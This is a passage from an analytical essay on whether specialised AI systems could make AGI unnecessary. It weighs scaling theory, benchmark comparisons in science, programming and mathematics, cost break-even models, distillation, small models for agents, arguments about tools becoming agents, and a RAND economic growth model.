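Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton, but they distinguish knowledge of a field from concentration on it. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still benefit from focusing on proteins. This is a fair reading of Sutton's essay, which is about methods, not how many tasks one system should do. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by the same general method, playing against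 itself, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. AlphaZero beat the leading programs in all three.

Even so, the bitter lesson is a problem for specialised systems. If scale usually improves performance more than built-in knowledge does, the systems trained at the largest scale have an advantage. These are mostly general models, because companies can sell them for so many purposes. A specialised system stays ahead only if it gains more from its focus than it loses from being trained at a smaller scale.

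### How capacity settles the theoretical dispute

Dalla Riva's theory makes it possible to say more exactly when a generalist should match a specialist. A language model never sees the world directly, so he asks which states of the world it treats differently and which it lumps together. The lowest prediction error it can achieve has two parts:

lowest loss = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

Y is the next word, C is the text so far, W is the true state of the world, and X is the group the model puts that state in. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with perfect knowledge of the world. The second, the "excess loss", measures how much the correct predictions differ between states that the model groups together. It is zero only if the model never groups together states that its tasks require it to distinguish.

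Dalla Riva concludes that a generalist with zero excess loss on a combined set of tasks will match or outperform specialists on each part of the set. Adding a task can require new distinctions, but the old ones still matter. A model that makes every distinction the whole set requires therefore makes all those needed for any single task, so a specialist cannot do better on that task.

Suppose that days are equally likely to be wet or dry and, independently, hot or cold. Umbrella sales depend only on rain, and ice-cream sales depend only on heat. A specialist in either product needs to distinguish two kinds of day. A generalist that can distinguish all four combinations predicts both products as well as the specialists do. But a generalist that can sort days into only two groups must predict at least one product less well. If it sorts them by rain, its ice-cream predictions are no better than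 tossing a coin. Dalla Riva proves more generally that if every model of a given type has to merge some states that its tasks require it to separate, the loss of every such model stays above the minimum.

So both sides can be right about models of different sizes. Tasks compete for capacity, as Goldfeder and colleagues say, when a model is too small for all of them, but they don't have to compete when it is large enough.

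The bet that a thousand narrow networks would outperform a single AGI with the same data, memory and computing power looks good only if their tasks have very little in common. Suppose each of a thousand tasks needs 9 units of capacity for things that all the tasks share, such as grammar or basic physics, and 1 unit for itself. The separate networks need 10,000 units altogether, while a generalist needs only 1,009 and could use the rest to improve. If the tasks had nothing in common, the generalist would need 10,000 units too, and it would also have to keep the tasks from interfering with each other. In machine translation, Zou and colleagues report that a model for hundreds of language pairs was 90 times the size of a model for one pair, which is still smaller than hundreds of separate models would have been together.

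The theorem about zero excess loss assumes that a model makes ideal use of the distinctions it has, which real models may not do. Nobody has shown that any large model reaches zero excess loss on a broad set of tasks. Dalla Riva tested his theory on very small models, where he could measure every relevant quantity, and he presents his claims about large models as predictions.

One of these predictions is that general models will be weakest on distinctions that rarely matter in their training data. If training favours simpler models, these distinctions disappear first because they don't improve predictions enough to justify the added complexity. Dalla Riva trained small models on Lisp, a programming language full of brackets, and varied how much of the code still had its brackets. He then measured how much better the models predicted properly bracketed code than code with the brackets shuffled.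 The score was about zero when none of the training code had brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did, and 0.78 when all of it did, so keeping the brackets in a tenth of the code produced more than half of the improvement. A general model that does badly in a specialised field may simply have had too little training data from that field.

### Security and testing

El-Mhamdi and colleagues base most of their case on aspects of quality other than accuracy. They accept that larger models trained on more data have performed increasingly well, but argue that these models are also easier to attack. Large and varied datasets make it harder to find and remove private information or examples planted to corrupt the model. A model that accepts long inputs also gives people more room to write prompts that bypass its restrictions.

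They also argue that engineers can test a specialised part separately and give it access only to what it needs. Their example is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short digital fingerprint. It does one well-defined thing, so experts have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and almost all modern software relies on it.

These are good reasons to choose a specialist for some jobs even if it is somewhat less accurate. But the security argument does not apply to every specialist. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system specialised if it offers few services to its users, however complicated it is inside. By that definition, a recommendation system with trillions of parameters is a specialist, and it would have most of the weaknesses they attribute to large models. They also warn that a tool fitted too closely to one setting may not work properly outside it.

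Their economic argument relies on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's finding that a less capable producer can still be useful to a more capable one by concentrating on what it does relatively well. Cost might therefore keep specialised systems in use even if a general system were better at everything.

### Comparisons in science

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. Experts wrote the questions from published papers and their own laboratory work, and many of these questions require the model to read a graph, a microscope image or some other experimental result. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, while the four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best science model scored 29.0%.

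Han and colleagues caution that their comparison does not separate the effect of specialisation from differences in model size, training and settings. All four science models also come from one family, including Intern-S1-Pro, whose developers call it a "Specializable Generalist". The four are broad models with additional scientific training, rather than narrow systems like AlphaFold, and the test covers 17 sub-fields. The results show that this kind of training has not been enough to catch up with the leading general models, but they provide almost no evidence about systems built for one task.

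Zou and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by testing Intern-S1-Pro against Biology-Instruction, a specialised language model, on 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins. Both models learned from the same underlying biological data. They also report how two leading general models did on these tasks.

| Model | Average score on the biology tasks |
|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro (general, trained on the biology data) | 52.5 |
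| Biology-Instruction (specialist, trained on the biology data) | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (general) | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 10.2 |

The first two scores come from one table and the last two from another, but Intern-S1-Pro has the same average in both, so the scales are probably the same.

The widest gap between the first two models was on predicting how strongly variants of a protein fluoresce, where Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 and the specialist 2.57. A score this low suggests that the specialist never learned the task, so the result is weak evidence about the limits of specialisation. Without that task, the general model's average lead falls from about 13 points to about 10. The specialist did better on four of the 21 tasks, including identifying families of non-coding RNA, where it scored 63.09 against the general model's 34.50.

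Intern-S1-Pro is also far larger than the specialist, and its developers had rewritten its biology data in more fluent language. Its better results could therefore come from its size, the better-written data or its breadth. Zou and colleagues favour the explanation that general reasoning ability helped the model learn more from the same data, but they were evaluating their own model and did not test a specialist of equal size.

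In the lower half of the table, the specialist easily beat two general models that were much more capable overall, presumably because those models had seen little data of this kind. Dalla Riva's theory would predict this. The most important factor here was whether a model had trained on the relevant data, which a general model can also do.

### Programming and mathematics

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of OpenAI's general model o1 that the company specialised for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and added a hand-designed procedure for generating thousands of candidate programs, grouping those that behaved alike and choosing which to submit. Under the contest rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points, placing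 it around the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored about 362, just enough for a gold medal.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without the hand-designed procedure. o3 scored about 396 with the normal 50 submissions. In some of its answers, it wrote a slow but simple solution first and used it to check a faster one, a technique that the engineers had not built in.

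OpenAI estimated the general model o1's rating on the contest site Codeforces at 1673. The additional training and the hand-designed procedure raised this to 2214, so specialisation helped a great deal when the underlying model stayed the same. The newer general model o3 then reached an estimated 2724 without the procedure. This shows that a specialist's lead can disappear within one generation of general models. It is not evidence that breadth itself improves programming, because OpenAI had given o3 much more training, including practice at programming.

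In 2024, Google DeepMind used two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, to solve four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 of the 42 points, a silver-medal standard. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. In 2025, a version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five problems and scored 35 points, a gold-medal standard. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, a specialised system that writes formal proofs, reached the silver standard that year.

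The general models had specialised help too. Google gave Gemini extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions, and advice on how to approach olympiad problems. The problems also change every year, so the 2024 and 2025 scores aren't strictly comparable. Formal provers still have the advantage that a computer can verify every step of their proofs, which can matter more than a higher score to someone who needs certainty.

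### Where specialists still lead

The strongest examples in favour of specialised systems come from other fields. AlphaFold 2 came first in the main international test of protein-structure prediction in 2020, and its predictions were often nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements. No general language model seems to predict structures nearly as well on its own.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, and it beat many tools that specialise in one of these combinations. Its designers also removed some of the earlier version's built-in knowledge about proteins, which supports Goldfeder and colleagues' view that a system can concentrate on a field while relying less on knowledge of it. But AlphaFold 3 is also an example of a broader system beating narrower ones, though within a field where the tasks have a lot in common.

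In weather forecasting, Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) was more accurate than the leading conventional system on about 90% of 1,380 measures, and it could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The conventional system was a physics simulation, also built specifically for weather forecasting. The result therefore shows that specialised AI can perform very well, but it doesn't show that specialised AI outperforms general AI, because no general model was included in the comparison.

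Chess does allow a direct comparison, and specialised systems are much stronger there. Programs such as Stockfish play far better than any human. When the data-science site Kaggle held a chess tournament for general language models in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won, but even in the final its opponent repeatedly gave away pieces for nothing.

Self-driving cars are specialised systems too, and Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than would be expected of human drivers. But general models have begun to contribute. In 2024, Waymo described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Gemini. Training it on planning, detecting objects and mapping the road together improved its performance at all three. At the time, it was too slow and needed too much computing power for practical use, and it could not use the cars' laser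 or radar sensors.

Protein prediction, weather forecasting and chess have three things in common. Data are plentiful, including large public databases of protein structures, decades of weather records, and as many chess games as a program can play against itself. Performance has a clear measure, such as the distance between predicted and real atoms or the result of a game. The input has a fixed format, such as a protein sequence, a grid of measurements or a chessboard. Driving fits this description less well, because dangerous situations are rare and good driving is hard to reduce to one number. That may be part of why self-driving cars took so long to develop, and why their developers are interested in general models.

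Programming and mathematics contests have plentiful data and a clear score, yet these do not seem to be enough to keep a specialist ahead. The format of the input may matter more. Contest problems are written in ordinary language, which general models handle best, while weather maps and electrical recordings are not. Intern-S1-Pro has a separate built-in module for measurements taken over time, such as brain signals and animal calls. On nine such tasks, it beat all the general models Zou and colleagues compared it with. On one of them it scored 88.3, while no other model scored above 17.9. Most of those models were small, so the module's design cannot explain the whole difference, but gaps this large suggest that the format matters.

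Many jobs have none of the three features. For example, nobody has a database of a million correct decisions about which experiment a laboratory should do next, or an agreed way to score such decisions. The evidence that specialised systems perform best comes from tasks that suit them unusually well.

### General models that use specialists

A general model can also use a specialised system without having to match its performance. ChemCrow, a chemistry system from 2023, connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools. Google's AI co-scientist, which is based on Gemini and proposes research ideas, can use AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape, as a biologist would.

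Using tools well is a skill in itself. Han and colleagues let eleven models search the web while answering their science questions, and ten could also run code. All eleven improved. Gemini 4 Argon, which could only search, rose from 54.9% to 56.1%, while Qwen3.8 Flash rose from 36.6% to 45.5%. The researchers traced 706 corrected answers to particular uses of the tools, more than a third of which involved using code to analyse an image. But they also traced 247 new mistakes to the tools. In almost half of these, the model failed to combine the tool's output with the rest of the evidence.

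The models had no specialised scientific software, which might have helped them more. Without tools, their most common mistake was misreading details in images, such as exact values on a graph. Measuring software could plausibly prevent many of these errors.

A specialised system's superiority at its own task is weaker evidence against the need for AGI than it first appears. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than a general model working alone, but a general model that calls AlphaFold gets the same prediction. To show that AGI is unnecessary, someone would have to compare people using specialised systems with a general system using the same ones. Any difference would then come from how well each chooses questions, notices predictions that look wrong, and decides what to do next.

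## When a specialised system is cheaper than a general one

Even if specialised systems gave no better results than a general one, people might choose them because they cost less to run. A small program that does one job usually needs less computing power per use than a large model that can do thousands. But someone has to pay to build the small program first, which only makes sense if it gets enough use for the savings to cover that cost.

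### A break-even model

Suppose a specialist costs F to build and c per use. A general model that already exists costs a to adapt to the task, mostly for writing and testing instructions, and g per use. After q uses, the specialist has cost F + cq in total and the general model a + gq. If the specialist costs more to set up but less per use, it becomes the cheaper option once q passes

q* = (F − a)/(g − c)

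With invented figures of F = $2 million, a = $0.1 million, g = $0.01 and c = $0.001, the break-even point is about 211 million uses. A spam filter for a large email service could easily reach that many, but a tool for checking the safety reports of one chemical plant never would.

If the general model's price falls to $0.005 per use, the break-even point rises to 475 million uses. It also rises if both systems get cheaper at the same rate. Halving both prices moves it from 211 million to 422 million uses, because each use saves half as much while the specialist still costs $2 million to build. Cheaper computing therefore helps general models even when both prices fall at the same rate. A lower building cost would help specialists. At $0.2 million instead of $2 million, the specialist would break even after about 11 million uses at the original prices.

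These figures leave out the cost of creating the general model. Suppose that cost is $1 billion. A task with 100 million uses costs $2.1 million with a specialised system and $1.1 million with the general model. The general model therefore saves $1 million per task, and it would need about 1,000 such tasks to recover the $1 billion.

Some tasks are done far more often than others, which makes a mix of specialised and general systems attractive. For example, ten tasks might have 500 million uses each and another 990 might have 1 million each, at the original prices.

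| Arrangement | Setting up and running | Total with the cost of creating the general model |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist for every task | $2,006 million | $2,006 million (no general model needed) |
| The general model for every task | $160 million | $1,160 million |
| Specialists for the ten large tasks, the general model for the rest | $134 million | $1,134 million |

Combining the ten specialists with the general model is cheapest. The specialists handle more than 80% of all uses, but the other 990 tasks, each of them rare, still need the general model because building a specialist for each would cost far more. The claim that specialists do the work as cheaply therefore holds only for a few high-volume tasks.

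People who think AGI is unnecessary can use the same calculation. AGI would have to compete with a combination of specialised systems and today's general-purpose models. If it cost another $100 billion to create and saved $1 million per task compared with that combination, it would need 100,000 such tasks to pay for itself.

### The same choice in computer chips

Buyers of computer chips have faced a similar choice for decades. A universal processor, such as the main processor in a laptop, can run any program, while a specialised one is less flexible but runs certain calculations faster and with less power. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, worked out when the specialised chip is the better purchase.

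Their model takes into account that universal chips keep improving. A specialised chip costs more, so the buyer could spend the same money on a series of universal chips over T years, each faster than the last. If universal chips improve at a rate of λ per year, the specialised chip breaks even when its initial speed advantage is

speed-up = ((1 + λ)^T − 1)/(T × ln(1 + λ))

A specialised chip is easier to justify financially when more chips share the fixed cost of designing it, which Thompson and Spanuth put at about $30 million with older manufacturing technology. The performance per dollar of general-purpose chips improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. This slowdown cut the number of chips needed to justify specialisation by more than four-fifths.

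| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed at 48% improvement a year | Chips needed at 8% improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The lowest thresholds are not realistic. With a production run of 15,000, each chip's share of the fixed cost is $2,000, and the formula implies that the buyer uses the chip for about 82 years. The thresholds also leave out the cost of rewriting software, which Thompson and Spanuth estimate at $11 per line, or about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines. Still, the direction of the result seems sound, and it matches what buyers did. Until 2010, only a handful of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers used specialised processors. The share of new entries using them then rose by about 3 percentage points a year. Google designed its own chip for neural networks after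 calculating in 2013 that it would have to double its data centres if each person used voice search for three minutes a day.

Thompson and Spanuth also describe a general technology that specialised ones replaced. In 1917, a sewing machine with its own electric motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. Hamilton-Beach sold a separate motor for $11.50 that people could attach to several appliances. But motors did not improve fast enough for one design to suit both a small fan and a powerful blender, so manufacturers eventually built a different motor into each appliance.

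Both examples suggest that specialised AI would become more competitive if general models stopped improving quickly. However, the chip example is awkward for supporters of narrow AI, because some of the most successful specialised chips, those for graphics and neural networks, now run the large general-purpose models.

### Falling prices and what companies buy

So far, general models have become cheaper much faster than universal chips did even in their best years. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index reported that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

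Smaller models have continued to improve since then. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, tested 36 open models released between mid-2024 and early 2026 on 500 real programming problems. Over that period, models with fewer than 40 billion parameters went from solving almost none of the problems to solving a substantial share. Some of this improvement may come from memorisation, since OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of these problems in training.

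Even a much slower fall in price can make a specialised system a losing investment. Suppose the system costs an extra $1.9 million to set up and $0.001 per use, and the task gets 100 million uses a year. The general model's price starts at $0.01 per use and halves every year. The specialised system then saves $0.9 million in the first year, $0.4 million in the second, $0.15 million in the third and $0.025 million in the fourth. After that, the general model is cheaper per use, and the specialised system has recovered only about $1.5 million of its extra set-up cost. If the general model's price had stayed at $0.01, the specialised system would have recovered the full amount in just over two years.

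A lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper, because newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. The most capable models are also still expensive. A company that always moves to the best model may see its costs rise even as the price of last year's abilities falls sharply.

Few companies seem to have turned language models into specialised systems. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in 2024 that companies had fine-tuned only 9% of the models they used in production. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular kind of work. The figure is old, and Menlo stands to gain from sales of general models. But Zhou and colleagues also say that people who want the best results from coding agents commonly run every task on the largest available model.

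Computing costs are only part of the explanation. El-Mhamdi and colleagues review economic research on why companies avoid relying on many suppliers. Each supplier adds transaction costs, and some work is hard to specify in a contract. Software products can also be worth more when they connect to each other, which is part of the appeal of a package such as Microsoft 365. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that such packages concentrate market power and can expose every customer to the same security failure. Those are good reasons for society to prefer specialists, but an individual buyer may give them little weight.

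### Small models for agents

An agent may call a language model dozens of times during one task, and many of these calls are routine, such as turning a request into a command in a fixed format. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that small models should handle most of them. It defines a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters. The paper reports that a model with 7 billion parameters costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion, and that a developer can fine-tune a small model in a few hours of computing on graphics chips. In the break-even model, these savings lower both c and F.

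Small models can do well at narrow jobs. Belcak and colleagues cite a Salesforce model with 8 billion parameters that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools. *Exstill* (2026), a proposal for a chip to run such models, cites another model of that size that outperformed one with 402 billion parameters at choosing from more than ten thousand tools.

It is much less clear how much of an agent's work small models could take over. Belcak and colleagues examined how three open-source agents use their models and estimated that fine-tuned small models could reliably handle about 40%, 60% and 70% of the calls, but they do not report testing this.

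They also answer several objections, including that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation and so will do better even at narrow tasks. They reply that developers can fine-tune the small model, let it reason for longer, and break the work into very simple steps. The last option works only if something else can break the work down well, and in some of the systems they describe, a large model does this.

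Another objection is that a popular general model benefits from economies of scale. Its provider can keep machines busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a specialist may sit idle. If renting a machine costs $2 an hour, a year's rent is about $17,500. If a general model charges $0.01 per use, a specialist on that machine needs about 1.75 million uses a year to cover the rent. Its owner may also have to employ people to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues accept the objection as valid and say "the jury is still out", although they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help small models. They also concede that large models have a head start because companies have already invested heavily in data centres and software for them.

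Zhou and colleagues estimated the savings more directly. They used recorded runs of two models to simulate a system that tries a model with 30 billion parameters first and switches to one with 355 billion if the smaller one fails or takes too long. The system solved as many programming problems as the large model alone and used 16.4% less computing time on graphics chips. On easy problems, it saved up to 33%. Sorting the problems in advance by their known difficulty would have raised the overall saving only to 17.9%.

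A saving of 16.4% is useful but small for a price difference of ten to thirty times. Hard problems still went to the large model, after the small one had already spent some computing time on them. Both models were general-purpose, so the result is only weak evidence of how much a fine-tuned specialist would save.

### The cost of failure

Comparisons of price per call can mislead when a task has many steps. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, compare models by what they use per completed task. If each attempt has L steps, each step uses r units of energy or money, and each step succeeds with probability p, then the average use per completed task is

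L × r/p^L

assuming that the agent runs each attempt to the end and starts again after a failure.

Suppose a small model gets each step right 95% of the time and a large one 99%, but the small one uses a tenth as much energy per step. On a 20-step task, the small model succeeds in about 36% of attempts and the large one in about 82%, so the small model's advantage in energy per success falls from ten times to about four. The advantage disappears at about 56 steps, and on longer tasks the large model uses less energy per success.

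Siraj and Barbati tested this idea with 15 open models on two artificial tasks, one of which was keeping a running total of a customer's order. In 88 cases, the ranking of two models reversed as tasks got longer, and in 72 of those, the task length they had predicted for the reversal fell within the observed range. At 20 steps, a model with 3 billion parameters used a tenth as much energy per completed task as one with 27 billion, but at 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion used almost four times as much as one with 8 billion.

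Small models do better if the agent notices a mistake early and stops, because a failed attempt then costs less. They do worse if a mistake can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong person. Fine-tuning could also make a specialist more reliable at each step than a large general model, and it would then be cheaper for tasks of any length. A specialist therefore has the best chance of saving money when its task is short or when training has made it very reliable.

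The money saved by using a smaller model can also be trivial compared with the value of the work. In an experiment with 40 tasks, *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) found that moving an agent from a small model to a large one raised its success rate by 26.7 percentage points and its cost by about $0.027 per task, or about ten cents for each additional success. If a person would otherwise have to spend five minutes fixing each failure, the large model is much cheaper overall.

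### Distillation

Many specialised systems are cheap to build because developers use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The developer gives the large model, called the teacher, thousands of inputs and records its answers, then trains the small model, called the student, to produce the same answers. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the student can learn from those too. For example, probabilities of 70% for an invoice, 25% for a receipt and 5% for a contract provide more information about a document than the single label "invoice".

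The Chinese company DeepSeek used text generated by its large R1 model to train several much smaller ones. Belcak and colleagues report that one with 7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

They recommend a similar procedure for agents. A developer runs the agent on a general model and records its calls. After collecting 10,000 to 100,000 examples, the developer removes personal information, groups the calls into recurring tasks, and fine-tunes a small model for each group, sometimes by distillation. The developer repeats the process as the agent's work changes.

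A specialised model made this way is cheap partly because someone else has already paid to create the general model. Without a general model to produce the training examples, people might have to write them. At a hypothetical price of $5 each, 100,000 examples would cost $500,000. The general model also often stays in use afterwards. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models as the default for agents but keeps large ones for the most difficult cases.

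Distilled specialists therefore depend on general models and do not replace them. If companies stopped developing general models because specialists had taken most of their customers, later specialists would have no better teachers to learn from. Some specialised systems do not depend on general models. AlphaFold, for example, learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had measured.

A distilled specialist does not need AGI as its teacher. Today's general-purpose models can already teach many routine tasks, so AGI could be unnecessary even if specialists keep relying on such models. But the case that cheap distilled specialists will make AGI unnecessary has to include the cost of the general models that train them.

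## How much demand for AGI would narrow AI leave?

Specialised systems could be better and cheaper than AGI at everything they do and still leave a lot of work undone. The remaining demand for AGI depends on how valuable that work is and on whether anyone would want AGI for other reasons.

### Aguirre's case for tools

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that tool AI can provide almost everything people want from AGI. He writes that if the world stopped short of AGI, "we may lose surprisingly little".

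He expects AI tools to speed up medical research and scientific progress, and to improve education and democratic decisions. For example, AI could trace a public claim back to the original data, mediate disputes, let someone put questions to a summary of a whole city's views, or rewrite existing software so that people can prove it secure. He is optimistic mainly because the world already has biologists and nuclear physicists, who need better tools more than they need replacements. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could already power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth".

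Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer to find without AGI, which he considers a real drawback. He also concedes that narrow systems can fail in unusual situations. His example is driving, which isn't as narrow as it looks. A fairly small system can drive reasonably well, he says, but driving reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the world. He also admits that pushing a system very hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two, so it may be hard to build an extremely capable general tool that nobody can easily turn into an agent.

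If AGI does have some enormous benefit that tools cannot provide, Aguirre would rather wait for it until people can build AGI safely. That is a reason to leave some demand for AGI unmet, but it doesn't show that there is none. Both his tools and Webb's estimate include general-purpose models, so "almost everything" is not a claim about narrow systems alone.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The independent writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools because they get more done and learn better.

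The argument about getting more done relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process speeds up when one of its steps gets faster. Suppose a decision takes ten hours, nine for analysis and one for a person to check the result. Removing the person would save a tenth of the time. If AI does the analysis a hundred times faster, the decision takes about 1.09 hours, and the person's check accounts for 92% of that. Unless the check also gets faster or disappears, the process can never run more than ten times as fast as it did originally. As the tool improves, its owner therefore gains more by removing the person, even if the decisions get slightly worse.

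Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

He adds that customers usually want results rather than advice. For example, someone who asks for directions wants to get to the destination, preferably without driving. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly explains that labs are building agents because users want them and because doing so makes business sense.

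An agent can also learn more efficiently because it can choose its own data, and a well-chosen example can teach it far more than a random one. Suppose a researcher wants to find a material's melting point, to the nearest degree, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. A system that chooses each test can start at 500 and halve the range every time, so it needs about ten tests. A system that tests random temperatures would need a thousand or more. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional, and it became superhuman only by playing against itself. Records of expert behaviour also rarely show how to recover from the worst mistakes, because experts avoid making them. An agent can also decide which parts of a problem to give more computation.

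Gwern also points out that an agent can do whatever a tool does by answering and taking no other action. So with enough data to learn when acting helps, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. He grants that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train, and that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or prevent their adoption.

Most of Gwern's argument is convincing about autonomy, but it shows very little about breadth. AlphaGo and the high-speed trading programs he discusses are narrow agents. A company could remove people from a thousand processes by using a thousand such systems, none of them close to AGI. The argument is therefore a much bigger problem for someone who wants AI to remain a tool than for someone who thinks specialised systems are enough.

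The computer scientist Boaz Barak separates intelligence from agency in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no goals of its own. Barak likewise thinks of language models as intelligence that an agent can borrow. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind an agent built on GPT-4 would go into training the model to predict text, because a system that had to act and wait for a reward could never complete trillions of training steps. Developers have since put much more effort into training by trial and error, so the share spent on predicting text is probably lower now.

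When readers raised Gwern's essay, Barak replied that he was not arguing against it. He agrees that agents are useful and does not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. He thinks of the two as specialising, with large predictive models supplying most of the intelligence and agents putting it to use.

If anything, Barak's view makes a lasting world of tools look less likely, because someone who already has the model can turn it into an agent with very little extra work. *Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could become an agent, in which someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan for achieving a goal. The plan may use the tool itself as an agent, since it is one of the most effective resources they have. Barak's forklift is also a general-purpose model, so his argument doesn't suggest that narrow systems are enough.

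### Which work needs a planner

A lot of work doesn't need a planning agent. A specialised system can translate a contract, classify a protein or find a defect on a production line without knowing what the customer is trying to achieve. Specialisation works especially well when the job changes little from day to day. People have also been bad at guessing which tasks need broad understanding. Many expected safe driving to require a humanlike grasp of the road, but self-driving cars seem to manage with much less. Aguirre therefore seems to concede a little too much to the case for AGI when discussing driving.

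Planning matters more when a situation is new and offers few chances to practise. Someone launching a product or running a research programme has to predict where different actions would lead and choose between them. Such work also rarely provides enough data to train a narrow system, so the practical way to automate it may be a system that can learn a new task from very few examples. That description is close to the definition of AGI.

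Breadth also makes it easier to coordinate tasks and adapt to change. Separate assistants for email, scheduling and travel would have to exchange a lot of information to arrange one business trip. A factory with highly specialised robots might have to replace them whenever it changed its product.

Specialised systems can still divide up some of this work. To help run a company, one system could propose plans, another could forecast the earnings from each plan, another could predict whether a panel of judges would find it legal and ethical, and another could break the chosen plan into tasks. Together, these systems would do much of a chief executive's planning. The combination is a planning agent, and it is also AGI if it can quickly take on unfamiliar kinds of work. A person could do one of the steps as a safeguard, but would delay the process relatively more as the other steps got faster.

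The work that narrow AI leaves is therefore likely to be new, have little data, or involve connecting other work. It may be a small share of all tasks but could account for a much larger share of the value.

### RAND's two worlds

The most detailed numerical estimate of what society would lose without AGI comes from *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND. It compares two imagined futures for an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI consists of narrow systems that assist people. In "Agent World", AI agents can copy themselves and do any work at least as well as people can.

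The two worlds have different equations for economic output:

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and L is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of workers each agent can replace, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10. He sets α, which reflects capital's share of output, at 0.35.

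Technology improves through research, but each discovery makes the next one harder to find. In Tool World, AI raises each researcher's output by 10% to 90%. In Agent World, AI agents become researchers themselves, each doing the work of 1 to 20 people. The number of agents depends on how much the economy invests in computing and how many agents can run on a given amount of it. Starting in a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, falling computing prices can make the number of agents grow faster.

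Since nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges.

| Scenario | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grows faster than Tool World's by 3.8 percentage points a year on average and by 2.6 at the median. By 2045 it is about 3.6 times as large on average, though Sytsma elsewhere says three times and nearly four times. A few extreme runs, in which Agent World ends up hundreds of times richer or more, raise this average. If each economy grew at its median rate for twenty years, Agent World's would be only about 1.65 times as large, which probably describes a typical run better.

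In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. This happened when agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

Most of the gains appear only when agents do nearly all the research. In runs where they make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth improves only slightly. Where they make up 90% or more, Agent World's lead exceeds 25 percentage points a year by 2045. Sytsma concludes that partly automating research may capture only a fraction of the benefit. However, some of this jump occurs because raising the agents' share from 50% to 90% increases the number of agents per human researcher from one to nine.

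### What the model assumes

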